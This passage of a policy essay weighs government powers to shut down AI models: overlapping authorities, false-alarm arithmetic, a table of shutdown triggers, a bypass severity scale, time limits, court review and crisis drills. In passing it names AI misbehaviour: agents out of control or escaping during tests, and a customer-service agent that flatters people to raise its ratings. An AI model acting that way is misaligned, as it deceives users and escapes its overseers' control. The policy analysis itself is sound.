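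The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide under the AI Kill Switch Act, ministers under the British amendment, and state officials under California's recommendations. The Commerce Secretary has already acted without any of these proposals. Several of these officials could end up with power over the same model, and an order from any one of them would be enough to shut it down. Suppose five offices each have a 5 per cent chance of ordering a mistaken shutdown in a given year. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one orders a mistaken shutdown that year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

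Having several offices that can order a shutdown also makes it less likely that a real emergency is missed. If each of five offices independently failed to act in 30 per cent of real emergencies, all five would fail in 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, of them. In practice the offices would probably read the same reports and make the same mistakes, so both this benefit and the added risk of false alarms would be smaller. Still, a country that keeps adding people who can order a shutdown should expect more false alarms, and it needs a quick way to reverse mistaken shutdowns.

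Deciding what to shut down is also difficult, because an order aimed at some users can cut off everyone, as the June order did. Officials who must respond proportionately therefore have to ask the company what it can technically do before deciding which order is narrowest.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wants much broader powers. Its paper *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes that governments should be able to "pull the plug" on several companies at once, and suggests infrastructure for an international switch. A broad switch might be the only effective response if several companies' agents were out of control together. But with such a switch, one false alarm could stop most of the AI services a country uses.

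### When would a shutdown be justified?

A trigger can fail by causing an unnecessary shutdown or by missing a real danger. The table gives a likely example of each failure for the June order and four other triggers.

| Power | Trigger | Possible false alarm | Possible missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A model no more dangerous than its rivals | Misuse by Americans |
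| AI Kill Switch Act | Any of four incidents, including pursuit of an unintended goal | A minor fault in a chatbot | An escape during a test |
| British amendment | Catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or life | A frightening forecast that proves wrong | Many small harms that add up |
| ControlAI's proposal | Evidence of an imminent AI emergency | A misread test result | A danger that becomes obvious too late |
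| OpenAI's internal rule | A severe alert that staff can't show to be false within 30 minutes | A legitimate security test | Anything the monitoring doesn't flag |

ControlAI's trigger is the vaguest, because it lets officials act in an emergency without defining one. OpenAI's is much more precise and probably produces more false alarms, but those false alarms matter less because the company pauses its own work and can restart it the same day.

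One part of the AI Kill Switch Act's definition, ten deaths or $100 million in damage, is easy to check, but only after the harm has happened. The part about unintended goals could apply before any harm, but it is very broad. For example, a customer-service agent that learns to flatter people for better ratings is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The Act requires a proportionate response, which should protect that agent from a full shutdown, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the power as one for models that pose "a catastrophic risk". Writing catastrophic risk into the definition too would be safer.

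False alarms can outnumber real ones even when officials are good at their jobs, because most reports of danger are not serious. Suppose researchers report 1,000 bypasses a year, of which five are dangerous. Officials recognise 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly raise the alarm over 2 per cent of the others. They would then raise about 24 alarms a year, of which four or five would be real.

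If an independent laboratory checked every alarm, confirming 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones, about six alarms would remain, and four of them would be real. But officials and the laboratory together would miss about one dangerous bypass a year, instead of one every two years. The check would also take time. A government could reduce the harm from delay by restricting the model briefly as soon as officials raise the alarm, and continuing the restriction only if the laboratory confirms the alarm.

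Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a scale that could make such checks more consistent. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. The scale is a sensible start, but companies are writing the standard by which officials would judge them. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is also a bypass already causing devastation in power grids or banks, so a government that waited for a bypass of that kind would act too late to prevent the damage.

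### Can prepared rules restrain a government?

The best reply to the presumed-emergency objection is that governments will act in a crisis whether or not they have prepared, and rules written in advance can limit what they do. For example, a law already in force in June could have let Lutnick restrict a model only if it gave attackers an ability that other public models lacked, and could have made any order lapse after 72 hours unless an independent laboratory confirmed the danger.

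Lutnick could still have cut off access on Friday evening. Over the weekend, the laboratory would have tried the Amazon technique on Fable and its rivals. If its results matched Anthropic's, the order would have ended on Monday evening, after three days instead of 18. If they matched Sacks's account, the government could have kept the models offline with far better evidence.

A time limit needs a restriction on renewals, because an order that expires every three days can continue indefinitely if the same official can extend it on the same evidence. Requiring a new finding for each extension would make the government justify a longer shutdown and make clear to the company what it has to fix.

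Courts can help, but they are slow and don't always agree. The closest example is the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which began on 27 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record supporting its actions as "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish and retaliate. That decision came six months after the blacklisting began.

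In September, a divided appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a related case. It held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. So a company can't be confident that judges will overrule an official who cites national security. A court can sometimes suspend an order while it considers the case, but judges would find it hard to decide over a weekend whether a bypass is dangerous. They can more easily decide whether an official recorded the evidence, applied the right test and met the deadline, if a law requires those things.

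That leaves someone else to make the technical judgement. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An AI executive has an obvious interest in such protection, but so does anyone who relies on the models.

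An independent judge of the facts is hard to find. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise, and Anthropic reports that its researchers found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the centre is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff would be checking an order from their own Secretary. Private evaluators often depend on AI companies for access. A panel drawn from both groups, which the government and the companies had to accept before any dispute arose, would be harder for either side to control.

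Even a well-written law adds to the government's powers unless it replaces the old ones. If Congress created a careful shutdown procedure but left export law unchanged, a Secretary who couldn't meet the new test might send another "is informed" letter, as in the June case. To restrain such improvisation, Congress would have to require officials to use the new procedure whenever they want to withdraw a model for safety reasons.

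Rules could also make shutdowns more common by making them look normal. The June order was unprecedented, and within 11 days it led to a letter from Congress and a lawsuit. The tenth order under a settled procedure might attract little attention. Prepared rules are a weaker answer to this part of the presumed-emergency objection than to any other, which is a reason to publish every order with the evidence for it.

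### What planning for many crises can fix

A government can avoid fixating on one imagined crisis by planning for many. The term "kill switch" encourages that fixation because, according to Wintermeier in *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think*, the metaphor hides how AI systems get out of control. People who picture a single machine with a single switch may overlook stolen copies, or a hospital that can't manage without it.

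Using varied scenarios corrects this. The capability-planning pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, for example, covered about 28 crises of four kinds. Planners who work through a theft, an escape and a series of small failures will notice that disconnecting one company's servers helps with only some of them, and may find that a measure such as keeping trained staff in hospitals helps with nearly all of them.

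But wider planning does little to reduce momentum. An agency that has prepared for 28 crises has more reasons to act than one that has prepared for a single crisis, and it may want a larger staff. Wider planning also doesn't keep officials within their normal limits. A long list of possible emergencies could even make it easier for them to find one that fits what they already want to do.

Some drills should be false alarms, in which the correct decision is to leave the model running, because these can weaken officials' habit of acting. In a drill, officials could receive an alarming report like Amazon's while a company insists that the danger is minor, and have to find out who is right before a deadline.
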